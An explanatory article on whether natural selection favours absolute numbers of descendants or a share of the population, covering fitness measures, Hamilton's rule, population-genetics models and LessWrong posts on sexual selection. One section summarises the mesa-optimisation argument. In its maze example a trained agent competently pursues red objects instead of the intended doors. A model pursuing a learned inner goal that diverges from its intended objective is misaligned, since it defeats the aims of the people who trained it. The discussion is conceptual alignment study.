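# Does natural selection favour more descendants or a larger share of the population?

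## Two ways to count success, and why AI researchers ask

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits become more or less common in a population because the organisms that carry them differ in how well they survive and reproduce. Charles Darwin set out the idea in 1859. In the twentieth century, Ronald Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and others rebuilt it as a mathematical theory of genes. The central quantity in that theory is fitness, a number that measures what selection favours.

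Biologists commonly measure evolutionary success in two ways. They count the descendants that a type of organism leaves, or they compare that count with what the rest of the population leaves. Both methods usually give the same answer about which type will spread, so switching between them does little harm. When the answers differ, it is unclear which measure, if either, selection optimises. AI researchers are interested in the question because a well-known argument about training AI systems uses human evolution as its example.

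A gene is a stretch of DNA that influences how an organism develops or functions. Each gene has a particular place in the genome, which is the organism's complete set of DNA. The different versions of a gene are called alleles. A beetle's shell-colour gene, for example, might have one allele for a green shell and another for a brown shell. In inheritance, parents pass alleles to their offspring. A bacterium copies its whole genome into each daughter cell. In a sexual species, each parent supplies half of the child's genome, so any one copy of an allele usually has a 50% chance of reaching a given child. A population is a group of organisms of one species that live in the same area and breed or compete with one another. If 300 of the 1,000 copies of the shell-colour gene in a population are the green allele, that allele has a share, or frequency, of 30%.

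In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, selection requires some heritable variation, and the struggle for existence plays roughly the role of a dog breeder who decides which animals mate. Suppose birds spot brown beetles more easily than green ones. More green beetles live to breed, their young inherit green shells, and the green allele's share rises without anyone choosing which beetles breed. Luck can also raise or lower that share, but "selection" refers only to the part of the change caused by the difference in shells.

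### Counting and comparing

Absolute fitness, written $W$, is the expected number of surviving offspring that an individual or a type leaves over one generation. "Expected" means averaged over the accidents of life: if half the members of a type leave no offspring and half leave four, $W$ is 2. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, count over one complete life cycle, so that survival enters the number as well as fertility. A plant that sheds 10,000 seeds, of which two grow up to shed seeds themselves, has an absolute fitness of 2. (That is simplest for asexual organisms, which the examples below assume. With two sexes the bookkeeping has to allow for each child having two parents.)

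A type with $W$ above 1 grows in number and a type with $W$ below 1 dwindles. Haldane used fitness in this way in 1927, when he gave the existing type a $W$ of exactly 1 and a new mutant slightly more, and worked out the mutant's chance of establishing itself. A type that doubles every generation multiplies about a thousandfold in ten generations and a millionfold in twenty. No organism keeps that up for long, so $W$ cannot stay fixed at such a high value. A high $W$ makes the population denser, and crowding then lowers $W$, an effect that biologists call density regulation.

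Relative fitness, written $w$, avoids the problem. It is a type's absolute fitness divided by that of some comparison, usually the average of the whole population:

$$w_i = \frac{W_i}{\overline{W}}$$

Here $W_i$ is the absolute fitness of type $i$ and $\overline{W}$ is the population's mean fitness. A type that leaves 2 offspring has a relative fitness of 0.5 when the mean is 4, and of 2 when the mean is 1.

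Suppose 100 individuals in a population of 1,000 belong to one type, and together they leave 200 offspring, doubling the type's number. If the whole population averages 4 offspring per individual, the next generation numbers 4,000 and the type's share falls from 10% to 5%. If the average is 1, the next generation numbers 1,000 and the type's share rises to 20%.

The general rule takes one line. Let $N$ be the size of the population and $p_i$ the share of type $i$. In the next generation the type has $N p_i W_i$ members and the whole population has $N\overline{W}$, so the new share is

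$$p_i' = \frac{N p_i W_i}{N\overline{W}} = p_i w_i$$

$N$ has cancelled, so anyone interested only in how shares change can ignore population size. This makes relative fitness very convenient. As Smith and colleagues recount, the geneticists James Crow and Motoo Kimura used a derivation of this kind in 1970 to justify models that assign relative fitness directly, without first calculating absolute numbers, and such models have become standard in population genetics. Modellers often give the ordinary "wild" type a score of 1, score the other types against it, and then divide by the average.

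A model that assigns only relative fitness takes population size as an assumption, so the population stays the same size however badly its members reproduce. The model therefore cannot show a population dying out because its members have become less fit. It also makes no sense to compare relative fitness across populations, because an individual with a score of 2 in a collapsing population may have fewer offspring than one with a score of 0.5 in a fast-growing population.

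Within a single population and generation, though, the two scores always rank types in the same order, because dividing every number by the same average doesn't change which is larger. A geneticist who asks which of two beetle types will become more common this year can use either score. The choice matters when the average differs between populations or centuries, or when a type's own spread changes how many offspring individuals of every type leave.

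There is also more than one way to count descendants. $W$ is a count per generation, but generations differ in length, so biologists sometimes use the Malthusian parameter, $r$, a lineage's growth rate per unit of time. In the simplest case, with a birth rate $b$ and a death rate $d$, $W$ equals $b/d$ and $r$ equals $b - d$. A type with $b = 0.2$ and $d = 0.1$ has a $W$ of 2 and an $r$ of 0.1. If both rates double, $W$ is still 2 but $r$ rises to 0.2, because the organisms reproduce and die twice as fast. Smith and colleagues point out that this difference can matter to selection. After a disaster that kills much of a population, the faster type fills the empty space sooner, even though its members leave no more offspring over a lifetime. The growth rate also has a relative form, the type's $r$ minus the population's average $r$.

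### Whose offspring count

A sterile termite worker leaves no offspring, so its absolute and relative fitness are both zero. Yet termites have produced sterile workers for a very long time. The biologist W. D. Hamilton gave the usual explanation in 1964. A worker shares many alleles with its relatives, so it passes those alleles on indirectly by helping them breed.

Hamilton's measure, inclusive fitness, is an individual's effect on its own reproduction plus its effects on its relatives' reproduction, each multiplied by relatedness. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, return to his original wording, which has two steps. The first is to subtract from an individual's offspring count whatever is due to its social surroundings. The second is to add the individual's effects, good and bad, on its neighbours' offspring counts, each multiplied by relatedness,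 which is one for a clone, one half for a full sibling, one quarter for a half-sibling, one eighth for a cousin and zero for a stranger.

Hamilton's rule follows from this. If a helper gives up $c$ offspring and a relative has $b$ more as a result (a different $b$ from the birth rate above), selection favours the help when $rb > c$, where $r$ now stands for relatedness. Suppose an animal gives up one offspring and its full sister raises three more as a result. Full sisters have $r = 1/2$, so $rb$ is 1.5, which is more than 1, and the helping trait spreads. Half-sisters have $r = 1/4$, so $rb$ is only 0.75 and the trait declines.

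This stripping prevents double counting. If a young bird helps at its mother's nest and later receives help at its own, the later benefit is credited to whoever provided it. Crediting it to both birds would overstate the benefit of helping. Wild and West add that the calculation removes only the ways in which an individual's social surroundings differ from the population's average, and leaves the average itself in. Lutz Fromhage and colleagues have instead proposed a "folk" version that puts the received help back. Wild and West reject this version, arguing that it does not by itself predict the direction of selection.

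Inclusive fitness determines who gets credit for an offspring, but not, by itself, whether selection maximises the number of descendants or the number relative to others. The weights it gives to relatives' offspring do already involve a comparison with the population. *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* defines relatedness as 1 between an individual and itself and 0 between that individual and a random member of the population. How much a cousin's children count therefore depends on which population is used.

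### The argument from evolution

Engineers specify an objective for scoring a modern AI system's output, rather than writing its behaviour by hand. They then run a learning algorithm that adjusts the system's many internal numbers, searching for a version that scores well. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked what happens if this search produces a system that itself searches.

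Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching. The learning algorithm is an optimiser, which they call the base optimiser, and the quantity it uses to select among possible systems is the base objective. The trained system will usually be more like the bottle cap. If it runs its own search, it is a mesa-optimiser (from a Greek word for "below"), and the goal that guides its search is its mesa-objective, or inner objective.

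The inner objective comes from training, not from a programmer. Training keeps whatever produces good scores, and more than one goal may do that. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns to find its way through mazes in which every door is red. The base objective gives it 1 point for reaching a door. An agent whose inner objective is to reach red things would earn the same points. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, an agent that seeks doors would still reach a door, but the agent that seeks red things would competently find its way to a red object instead. Hubinger and colleagues call the task of closing this gap between base and inner objectives the inner alignment problem. The outer alignment problem is the separate matter of whether the base objective captures what the programmers wanted.

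Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an example from outside computing. They write that, to a first approximation, evolution selects organisms for their inclusive genetic fitness. Most organisms, including plants, only follow rules of thumb that evolution has selected. Human brains also search for ways to reach goals, which is how humans came to do something as new as building computers. But humans tend not to care how common their alleles are in the population, so they can do badly by evolution's objective. They may, for instance, decide not to have children. In the paper's terms, evolution is the base optimiser, human brains are mesa-optimisers, and the brains' inner objective differs from evolution's base objective.

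*Mesa-Optimization*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion takes place, gives a simpler version, in which natural selection optimises for reproductive fitness and produced humans, humans are optimisers, and humans are therefore mesa-optimisers of natural selection. Hubinger and colleagues were more cautious. They grant in a footnote that the real situation is more complicated and call the comparison "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)", and their main arguments about machine learning do not rest on it.

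Still, their passage describes evolution's objective in two ways. It begins with inclusive genetic fitness, which counts an individual's effects on numbers of offspring, and a paragraph later it refers to the frequency of alleles in a population, which is a share. Switching between the two is harmless for most purposes. It would matter in the maze example, but it can be avoided there because the programmers wrote down the base objective and anyone can check what the agent did against it. Nobody wrote one down for evolution, so biologists have to work out from the theory of selection what the objective is, if there is one. Until they do, nobody can say that humans depart from it.

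A couple with two children lose share for their alleles where couples average four children, but gain share where couples average one. A woman who has no children may still pass on more of her alleles by helping her full sister raise five more children than the sister otherwise would. If she gave up two children of her own to help, her inclusive-fitness effect is half of five, minus two, or plus 0.5, so by Hamilton's rule selection favours her behaviour. A person who chooses to have no children and does nothing for relatives does badly on all these measures, leaving fewer copies of their alleles and a smaller share. For the species as a whole, the number of allele copies has grown enormously, but the shares of the alleles at any one place in the human genome always add up to 100%, whether there are ten thousand humans or eight billion. People who agree on those facts still disagree about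 whether humans count as a success or a failure of selection.

This discussion involves three views of what selection optimises. The conventional view in population genetics is that selection works on shares, so an allele succeeds by becoming more common relative to the alternatives at the same place in the genome. *Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization*, the 2024 LessWrong post that raised the question in this form, proposes instead that the number of descendants is basic and that optimising for a share of one's species arose with sexual reproduction. The third view is that selection maximises no single quantity. Birch (2016) comes close to this view in *Natural Selection and the Maximization of Fitness*. He concludes that it may be a mistake to look for a universal principle of maximisation in theory alone, and that biologists might do better to look for principles that hold under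 particular conditions and then show that a given trait evolved under them.

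## The view that selection works on shares of a population

The conventional view appears in introductory teaching as well as in research. LibreTexts's *Natural Selection*, a chapter in a free online biology textbook, teaches that an individual's fitness relative to the rest of its population matters, not its absolute fitness. This view suits geneticists' work. Orr (2009), in *Fitness and its role in evolutionary genetics*, describes fitness as something geneticists use to predict changes in a population's genetic make-up, which are changes in shares.

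Nobody in the debate disputes the equations behind this view, but it is much less clear that they imply selection optimises share of the population.

### From numbers to shares

The equations begin with numbers. Suppose $n$ individuals belong to one type and each leaves $W$ offspring on average. The next generation then has

$$n' = Wn$$

members of that type. Bertram and Masel (2017), in *Density-dependent selection and the limits of relative fitness*, start from this equation for organisms that carry a single copy of each gene. Dividing by the size of the new population, $\overline{W}N$, gives the share derived earlier, $pW/\overline{W}$, and subtracting the old share, $p$, leaves the change:

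$$\Delta p = p\left(\frac{W}{\overline{W}} - 1\right)$$

A type gains share if its members leave more offspring than the population average, and loses share if they leave fewer. The same arithmetic works for alleles in a sexual species if $W$ is the average number of copies that a copy of the allele leaves in the next generation.

Suppose two asexual types have 100 members each. Members of the first leave 2 offspring on average and members of the second leave 1.5, so the population average is 1.75. The first type's share rises by 0.5 × (2/1.75 − 1), or about 0.071, from 50% to 57.1%. The offspring counts give the same share, since 200 of the 350 offspring belong to the first type. After a second generation the counts are 400 and 225, and the first type's share is 64%. After ten generations there are 102,400 of the first type and about 5,767 of the second, so the first makes up 94.7% of the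 population.

The first type's relative fitness falls as it spreads, even though its members always leave exactly 2 offspring. It starts at 2/1.75, or about 1.14. By the tenth generation, most of the population belongs to the first type, the average has risen to about 1.97 offspring, and the type's relative fitness has fallen to about 1.01. Once a type has taken over completely, its relative fitness is exactly 1, because the population average is then the type's own average.

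It is often easier to follow the ratio of the fitter type to the less fit type. *Population Genetics Course*, a set of teaching notes from the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences (ICTS) in India, gives the less fit type a score of 1 and the fitter type $1+s$, where the selection coefficient $s$ measures the fitter type's advantage. The population average cancels out of the ratio, which grows by a factor of $1+s$ every generation. In the example, $1+s$ is 2/1.5, or 4/3. Ten multiplications by 4/3 turn a ratio of 1 to 1 into about 17.8 to 1, so the fitter type again makes up 94.7% of the population.

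When $s$ is small, the ratio takes roughly $\ln(k)/s$ generations to grow by a factor of $k$. An allele with a 1% advantage therefore needs about 690 generations to go from one copy in a thousand to half of all copies. If it starts a thousand times rarer, at one copy in a million, it needs about 1,380 generations, or twice as long.

Many organisms breed continuously rather than in separate generations. For them the growth rate $r$ replaces $W$, and the type's numbers change at the rate $dn/dt = rn$. The whole population grows at the average rate, $\overline{r}$. Since $p = n/N$, the ordinary rule for differentiating a fraction gives

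$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{rn}{N} - \frac{n}{N}\,\overline{r} = p(r - \overline{r})$$

If there are only two types, and $s$ now stands for the difference between their growth rates, this becomes $dp/dt = sp(1-p)$ for the faster-growing type. The product $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when that type makes up half the population and only about 0.01 when it makes up 1% or 99%. A favoured type's share therefore rises slowly at first, quickly around the halfway point, and slowly again as its rival becomes rare.

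### What the equations ignore

Multiplying every type's fitness, $W$, by the same number, $k$, doesn't change the shares. The ratio of a type's fitness to the average becomes $kW/k\overline{W}$, and $k$ cancels. The two types above would therefore have the same shares after ten generations if both had half as many offspring in each generation, or a quarter as many.

| Offspring per individual | First type after ten generations | Second type after ten generations | First type's share |
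|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1.5 | 102,400 | about 5,767 | 94.7% |
| 1 and 0.75 | 100 | about 5.6 | 94.7% |
| 0.5 and 0.375 | about 0.1 | about 0.005 | 94.7% |

In the top row the population has grown more than five-hundredfold. In the middle row it has shrunk by almost half, and in the bottom row it has very probably died out, because the expected number of survivors is about a tenth of one individual. The share equation gives the same 94.7% each time. (In the bottom row that figure compares expected numbers. An actual population with nobody in it has no shares at all.)

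Similarly, adding a constant to every $r$ doesn't change the continuous equation, because $\overline{r}$ rises by the same amount and the difference between them stays the same. Suppose two types start with 100 members each and grow at 3% and 1% a year. After a century there are about 2,009 of the first and 272 of the second. If a new disease lowers both rates by 4 percentage points, there are about 37 and 5 instead. The first type makes up 88% of the population in both cases.

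The multiplier can change from year to year. A wet spring may double everyone's offspring and a drought may halve them, but a geneticist who knows only the ratio between the two types can still work out the shares. This is a strength because someone studying the spread of an allele can often leave out the weather, the food supply and most other ecological factors.

The share equation works only if good and bad times multiply every type's $W$ by the same factor. Crowding may affect types differently. Making many seeds helps a plant in an empty field, but in a full one it may do better with fewer seeds that compete well. The selection coefficient then depends on population size. Bertram and Masel point out that the share equation is incomplete in such cases, because it needs a companion equation for population size, which selection may itself alter. They add that frequency-dependent selection,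 where a type's fitness depends on how common each type is, does not cause the same problem, because the model already tracks the shares.

Geneticists have usually defended constant relative fitnesses as an approximation that holds when selection is weak and population size changes slowly. Bertram and Masel built a model to test whether the approximation can also hold under strong selection. Each adult holds one territory and scatters its young at random. Young that land on the same empty territory enter a lottery for it, which better competitors are more likely to win. Some of the adults then die. Types can differ in how many young they produce, how often their adults die and how well their young compete.

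Constant relative fitnesses described the shares almost exactly when strong selection acted on just one of these traits. This is partly because, when far more young are born than can find a territory, selection among them can be severe without leaving territories empty. The approximation failed when strong selection acted on two or more traits at once, or when the population was far from its equilibrium size. Those exceptions may matter outside the model, since wild fruit fly populations go through large booms and crashes while the changing seasons strongly favour different alleles in turn. Bertram and Masel's model covers only asexual organisms and leaves out chance, so it can't show how often real populations meet its conditions. Its results do suggest that share equations are more robust than their usual defence implies.

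### Haldane's mutant and the Wright-Fisher population

Smith and colleagues distinguish between assigned and derived fitness. Assigned fitness is what the modeller puts in, usually some measure of survival and reproduction over a short period. Derived fitness is what the modeller then works out about the long run, such as the probability that a mutation will take over a population. Each model they discuss has at least one of each, so one biologist may use "fitness" to mean the input to a calculation while another uses it to mean its result.

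Haldane's 1927 calculation for a single new mutant assigns absolute fitness: a $W$ of 1 for the existing type and $1+s$ for the mutant. Let $E$ be the probability that the mutant's line eventually dies out. That happens if the mutant leaves no offspring, or if it leaves one and that one's line dies out, or if it leaves two and both lines die out, and so on. If $P_i$ is the probability of leaving $i$ offspring, then

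$$E = P_0 + P_1E + P_2E^2 + P_3E^3 + \dots$$

Haldane assumed that offspring numbers follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that appears when many possible offspring each have a small, independent chance of surviving. The right-hand side then adds up to $e^{-(1-E)(1+s)}$. Writing $Q$ for the probability of survival, $1-E$, gives

$$1 - Q = e^{-Q(1+s)} \approx 1 - Q(1+s) + \frac{Q^2}{2}$$

when $s$ and $Q$ are small. Most of this cancels, leaving $Q \approx 2s$. A mutant with a 1% advantage has only about a 2% chance of establishing itself, and the chance is lower still if offspring numbers vary more than Haldane assumed.

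That derivation does not use the population average. The ICTS notes therefore conclude that, whatever the fitness of the rest of the population, a mutant is certain to die out if its absolute fitness is 1 or less and has some chance of lasting if it is above 1.

The Wright-Fisher model, named after Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher, assigns relative fitness instead. The modeller fixes the population size at $N$. In each generation, all the adults reproduce and die, and $N$ new adults replace them. A random draw picks each new adult's parent, and a type's chance in the draw is proportional to its share of the population multiplied by its relative fitness. Annual plants, which set seed once and die, fit this description fairly well. Bertram and Masel describe the model as having an infinite supply of young, of which exactly $N$ survive.

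In this model, absolute fitness follows from the assigned scores and the rule for population size. Because $N$ stays the same, individuals must leave one surviving offspring each on average, so a type's absolute fitness is its assigned score divided by the average score. If the modeller had made the population double every generation, the same scores would have produced absolute fitnesses twice as high.

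The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same mutant. Suppose the existing type leaves 0.95 offspring on average, the mutant leaves 0.98, and these numbers don't change. The mutant is about 3% fitter than the existing type, so in a Wright-Fisher model with a large population it has roughly a 6% chance of taking over. Under Haldane's method, both types are certain to die out because each leaves fewer than one offspring on average.

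Suppose that the existing type leaves 1.05 offspring and the mutant leaves 1.02. Haldane's method gives the mutant's line about a 4% chance of surviving indefinitely, while its share of the population shrinks by about 3% a generation. In a large Wright-Fisher population, the mutant would almost certainly disappear. So a line can keep leaving more descendants indefinitely while its share falls towards zero, but only if the population can grow without limit, which no real population can. Smith and colleagues say that biologists rarely assign a constant $W$ except when they study a rare new mutant.

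Fixing the population's size lets modellers calculate things that they can't with Haldane's method. In his model a slightly harmful mutation always dies out, but in a Wright-Fisher population it occasionally takes over by luck, because some line has to fill the $N$ places. The Wright-Fisher model also gives the average time that a successful mutation with advantage $s$ takes to spread to everyone, which is about $2(\ln(sN) + 0.577)/s$ generations. With a 1% advantage and a population of a million, that is about 1,960 generations. Such calculations helped show biologists that selection works fast enough to be a major cause of evolution.

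A drawback of this model, mentioned earlier, is that low fitness never shrinks the population. Suppose ten mildly harmful mutations take over a population one after another, each cutting the number of offspring by 5%. Together they cut it by about 40%, which could easily drive a real species extinct. In the model, every individual's relative fitness returns to 1 after each takeover, because they all carry the mutation.

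Dividing by the average also removes the information needed to compare two populations. If bacteria average 0.5 offspring per cell in one flask and 3 in another, a strain with a relative fitness of 1.2 in the first leaves 0.6 offspring per cell, while a strain with a relative fitness of 0.8 in the second leaves 2.4.

### Whether selection optimises share

People tend to confuse two claims about shares. The algebra establishes that the equations describe how shares change. It does not settle whether selection optimises an allele's share in the sense that a chess program optimises its chance of winning.

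The share equation holds for any set of offspring counts, whatever caused them, so we can't tell from it alone what selection optimises. Suppose a falling tree happens to kill half the green beetles in a wood and none of the brown ones. If a biologist uses the beetles' actual offspring numbers instead of the expected ones, the equation gives the correct new shares, even though shell colour had nothing to do with which beetles died.

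The derivation also starts from $n' = Wn$. A biologist who thinks that numbers of descendants are basic can accept every line of it and add that the counts determine the shares but not the reverse. The mathematics therefore doesn't support the share view alone. It doesn't prove the rival view either, since a quantity can come first in a calculation without being anything's objective.

A claim about optimisation needs a quantity that selection tends to increase, or at least one on which surviving traits score better than the available alternatives. If the quantity is relative, it can't be a total or average over the whole population, because the shares of all the types add up to 100% in every generation and the average relative fitness is always exactly 1. The claim therefore has to be about the share of a particular allele. Alleles with above-average fitness do gain share, but this only restates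 the equation in words. It gives no reason to describe the gain as the pursuit of share rather than as a by-product of leaving more offspring than the others.

The usual arguments for relative fitness do not supply that reason either, because they are about which scale to use. Crow and Kimura's derivation shows that modellers can leave out absolute numbers when calculating shares. Others have defended relative fitness through measurement theory, the study of what it takes for a number to represent something properly.

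In a review posted as a preprint and not peer reviewed, Smith and colleagues explicitly decline to claim that selection maximises any of the forms of fitness they examine. They ask only which strategies tend to evolve. They also borrow a list of the purposes for which biologists have wanted a measure of fitness, including predicting short-term changes in gene frequency, judging whether a trait is an improvement, and describing where evolution ends up. In their scheme, a type's growth rate minus the population's average serves the first purpose, but they don't assume that it serves the others.

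A defender of the share view could reply that geneticists also define long-run success in terms of shares. A common derived measure is the probability that an allele reaches fixation, a share of 100%. Smith and colleagues themselves use the ratio of the probability that allele 1 takes over a population of allele 2 to the probability that allele 2 takes over a population of allele 1.

Sometimes each of two types can invade a population of the other, so both persist and neither normally reaches 100%. Their ratio is then little guide to what selection favours. For these cases, Smith and colleagues propose adding up the number of a mutant's descendants alive at each moment, from its arrival until its line dies out, and comparing that total with the total when the two types swap roles. This method still compares the two types, but it does so by their numbers of descendants.

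The other difficulty is that selection isn't the only thing that makes an allele common. Suppose allele 1 is twice as likely to take over from allele 2 as the reverse, but mutation turns allele 1 into allele 2 ten times as often as it turns allele 2 into allele 1. If mutations are rare, the whole population will have allele 2 about five times as often as it has allele 1, even though selection favours allele 1. A large share is therefore poor evidence, on its own, of what selection has been favouring.

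The word "common" can refer to a genotype's numbers or to its share of the population, so an argument can switch between the two unnoticed. The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that when a genotype (an organism's particular combination of alleles) is "its own worst enemy", its fitness will fall as it becomes more common. *Negative Frequency-Dependent Selection Is Frequently Confounding* objects that this effect usually depends on numbers, not shares. In a population with only one genotype, that genotype's share stays at 100%, but its growth rate still falls as its numbers approach the most that the habitat can support.

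The best reason for thinking of selection as a contest over shares is that populations can't grow forever. Over a long enough period, a population that neither explodes nor dies out must average close to one surviving offspring per individual, so an allele that keeps gaining in number has to do it mainly by displacing others. But this argument supports the rival view just as well, because when $N$ is constant, the number of copies of an allele is its share multiplied by a fixed number. We can't use a Wright-Fisher population to tell whether selection was optimising the count or the share, because the modeller has chosen to hold $N$ fixed.

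## The view that descendants are basic and shares are a product of sex

In a population of fixed size, an allele can gain copies only by gaining share. *Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization* starts instead with all the DNA on Earth, which has no fixed limit. Organisms as a whole may copy more DNA this century than last, so one lineage can leave more descendants without another leaving fewer. Food and space run out locally, in any particular forest or back garden. Lorec, the pseudonymous LessWrong user who wrote the post, takes an allele's eventual number of descendants as the basic quantity. On this view, selection favours fighting neighbours only as far as doing so adds to that number.

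Those neighbours include prey, predators and other species that eat the same food, so there is no special reason to compare the organism with its own species. The introductory page *Evolution*, also on LessWrong, takes the more familiar view that evolution selects for one clear criterion, "relative reproductive fitness". Lorec suspects that biologists adopted this view because it is true of sexual species, and then applied it to selection in general.

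According to Lorec, sexual reproduction puts a boundary around the breeding population. Within it, an allele competes with its alternatives for the same places in the next generation's genomes. Selection then acts only on the allele's share of the species, regardless of how the allele affects the species' size.

Suppose an allele accounts for 100 of the 1,000 copies of a gene in some species. In one case, it leads its carriers to find a new food that everyone then eats, and the population grows by 20%. The allele now has 120 copies, but its share is still 10%. In another case, it makes its carriers drive others away from food, and it ends up with 115 copies while the total stays at 1,000. Its share is now 11.5%, so it is replacing its rivals even though it has fewer descendants than in the first case.

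But this would also happen in a pond of asexual cells. A cell that suppresses its neighbours gains share from them without any mating, and biologists know of many real cases among microbes. Sex changes what an allele competes against. An allele in a bacterium usually stays with the rest of its genome, so its fate depends on how that lineage fares against anything that uses the same resources, including other species. An allele in a sexual species moves from genome to genome within a shared stock of alleles, the gene pool, where its direct rivals are the other versions of the same gene. So Lorec has a good case that sex makes the species a natural baseline, but a much weaker one that competition for share began with sex.

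### The replies from biology

Lorec expected biologists to dismiss the proposal as a quibble about words, but gave reasons to take it seriously. It might help explain why sexual reproduction took over. It might also give AI researchers a second natural example of mesa-optimisation. There would be one step from natural selection to sexual selection and another from sexual selection to human values, instead of a single step from natural selection to human values.

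The commenters mostly replied that biologists had already addressed this question. One pointed to density-dependent selection, in which crowding affects some types more than others, as it can in Bertram and Masel's model of the lottery for territories. This commenter said that how fast a whole population grows is a question for ecology, and that outsiders know less ecological theory than population genetics.

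Lorec answered that models of density-dependent selection still assume that selection works on relative fitness, and only give biologists a reason to be careful about the baseline. The question in the post was whether selection optimises fitness relative to any baseline at all. The principle that whatever reproduces becomes more common doesn't imply that it does. Lorec says that sexual species seem to evolve towards larger shares within the species, but regards this as an observation rather than a consequence of the theory.

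The commenter also argued that the original derivations of selection use absolute fitness, and that relative fitness is only a "reparameterization", a way of rewriting the same quantity that is convenient when population size is constant. When size varies and a type's advantage varies with it, the commenter said, modellers go back to absolute fitness. The commenter also cited a model by Orr in which alleles raise relative fitness only by raising absolute fitness, and in which extra fertility brings diminishing returns. Another critic complained that the post attacked a popular-science version of evolution. When asked what biologists do believe, this critic said only that the answer was complex and was in textbooks and papers.

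The reparameterisation reply is correct, but it doesn't really weaken the view of Lorec, who also thinks that absolute numbers are more basic. If relative fitness is only a convenient way to rewrite absolute numbers, that is a reason not to say that selection optimises it.

Lorec's answer also has a gap. An observation has to be something that could have turned out differently, but once a biologist has picked a comparison group, any allele that leaves more copies than the group's average gains share by arithmetic, in bacteria as much as in birds. To make the claim empirical, Lorec would need a testable prediction, such as "traits that harm rivals without adding to the species' numbers are more common in sexual species than in similar asexual ones". Neither of Lorec's posts makes that comparison.

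### A card game with two kinds of player

Lorec (2024) took the idea further that November in a follow-up, *Sexual Selection as a Mesa-Optimizer*, which returns to Darwin's treatment of natural and sexual selection as two mechanisms. In Darwin's scheme, natural selection worked through deaths. Sexual selection worked through a struggle for mates between members of one sex, usually the males, and the loser didn't die but left few or no offspring. Lorec thinks later biologists were wrong to fold the two into a single mechanism, and that separating them again might explain why most plants and animals still reproduce sexually, why they come in distinct species, and why members of the same species spend so much effort on fighting and cheating one another.

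In the 1970s, the biologist Robert Trivers analysed these conflicts between parents and children, between mates, and between rivals. Lorec argues that natural selection in Darwin's narrow sense can't explain them, because animals rarely starve their own kind to death by outcompeting them for food. Lorec offers the claim about starvation only as an impression, and it fits poorly with the first post, in which scarce resources limit reproduction everywhere. A shortage can also reduce the number of young an animal raises without killing any adults.

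Hamilton's rule explains one of these conflicts more simply. Suppose a chick can beg for extra food that would let it raise 3 more offspring over its lifetime, but its full siblings would then go short and raise 4 fewer in total. The mother is equally related to all her young, so she loses by giving in. The chick is related to itself by 1 and to its siblings by 1/2, so its net gain is 3 minus half of 4, which is 1, and selection favours begging. If the mother reproduced by cloning, the chick would be related to its siblings by 1, the result would be 3 minus 4, and the conflict would disappear. Lorec is therefore right that sex plays a part in family conflicts, but it causes this one by making relatives genetically different, without any competition for mates.

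Lorec's own explanation rests on a thought experiment based on the trading-card game *Magic: The Gathering*. Each organism is a bot that plays the game, and its deck is its genome. All the bots play equally well, so only the decks make a difference. They move around a grid full of weak filler bots, playing at least 12 rounds a day and moving one square after each round. A bot starts with 10 points and gains 10 for every win over a filler bot. When two of the main bots meet, they must play each other at least ten times, and each win or loss is worth only 1 point. Every bot's score also falls by about 5% per unit of time. Bots die when their score reaches zero, and these deaths represent natural selection.

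Bots can reproduce once they are 60 days old. Type A bots are asexual, and every 10 days each one copies itself with a few random changes to the cards. Type B bots are sexual, and every 10 days each one spends up to 5 days looking for a compatible partner. If it finds one, the two bots combine half of each deck into one new bot, with the same rate of random changes. Two type A bots therefore make two new bots in the time that two type B bots need to make one, even before counting search time. Type A can also grow from a single founder, whereas type B may need thousands to avoid inbreeding.

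Lorec supposes that type A at first spreads over nearly the whole grid, while type B survives only in small pockets. The pockets drift apart until a deck that combines cards from two of them often doesn't work. The cards that influence mate choice then become the important ones. Some make a bot mate with almost any partner, so some of its offspring fail, while others make it choosy, so it has to search for a long time. The first kind looks better in the short run, but Lorec argues that the second is more successful over a million generations.

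Lorec's reason is that choosy bots have to compete for one another. The suitors in each generation are the offspring of those that won mates in the previous one, so the contest keeps getting harder even if the outside world doesn't change. Lorec compares this to self-play, in which an AI program gets better at a game by playing copies of itself. This practice is supposed to make the decks of choosy bots better at beating filler bots and at preying on their indiscriminate relatives. It is also supposed to explain the fighting and cheating. When two males court one female, one succeeds at the other's expense, so a species that improves through such contests will get better at winning zero-sum games.

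The rules of the game don't support this ingenious story very well. Type A bots also have to play each other at least ten times whenever they meet, so they too face opponents that improve from one generation to the next. Only the sexual bots have mate choice, and that speeds up adaptation only if the decks that win mates also help bots survive. Lorec assumes this connection without giving a mechanism.

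The million generations are also a problem, because a choosy card can't survive on benefits that arrive in the distant future if it disappears in the first fifty generations. Lorec answers that the cards still in play at the end will look, in hindsight, as though something had chosen them with foresight. That is true of the survivors, but it doesn't explain how they got through the early generations. If failed offspring are a big enough loss, a choosy card benefits immediately by avoiding bad matches. This more ordinary explanation doesn't need self-play, and avoiding bad matches would also help to keep species distinct.

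Nobody appears to have run the game. Lorec says that somebody could program a version of it, but doesn't necessarily expect the results to clearly support the hypothesis, which concerns selection on an evolutionary timescale. This is a fair warning about small simulations, but it also means that a failed simulation would be weak evidence against the theory.

### The twofold cost of sex

Type B's slow start in the card game represents a real problem in biology. Suppose each female in a stable sexual population leaves one surviving daughter and one surviving son. A mutant female who clones herself, and whose young survive just as well, leaves two daughters, each of whom also leaves two daughters. After ten generations there are 1,024 cloning females. If the population has 1,000 sexual females, clones make up just over half of all females by then, and 99.9% after twenty generations. Crowding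 would keep the real numbers far lower, but if it affects both kinds equally, the ratio of clones to sexual females still doubles every generation.

Biologists call this the twofold cost of sex. In this version, the disadvantage comes from producing sons, who take up half of a mother's effort and bear no young themselves. It would disappear if fathers helped enough for a couple to raise twice as many young as a female alone, but in most species they don't.

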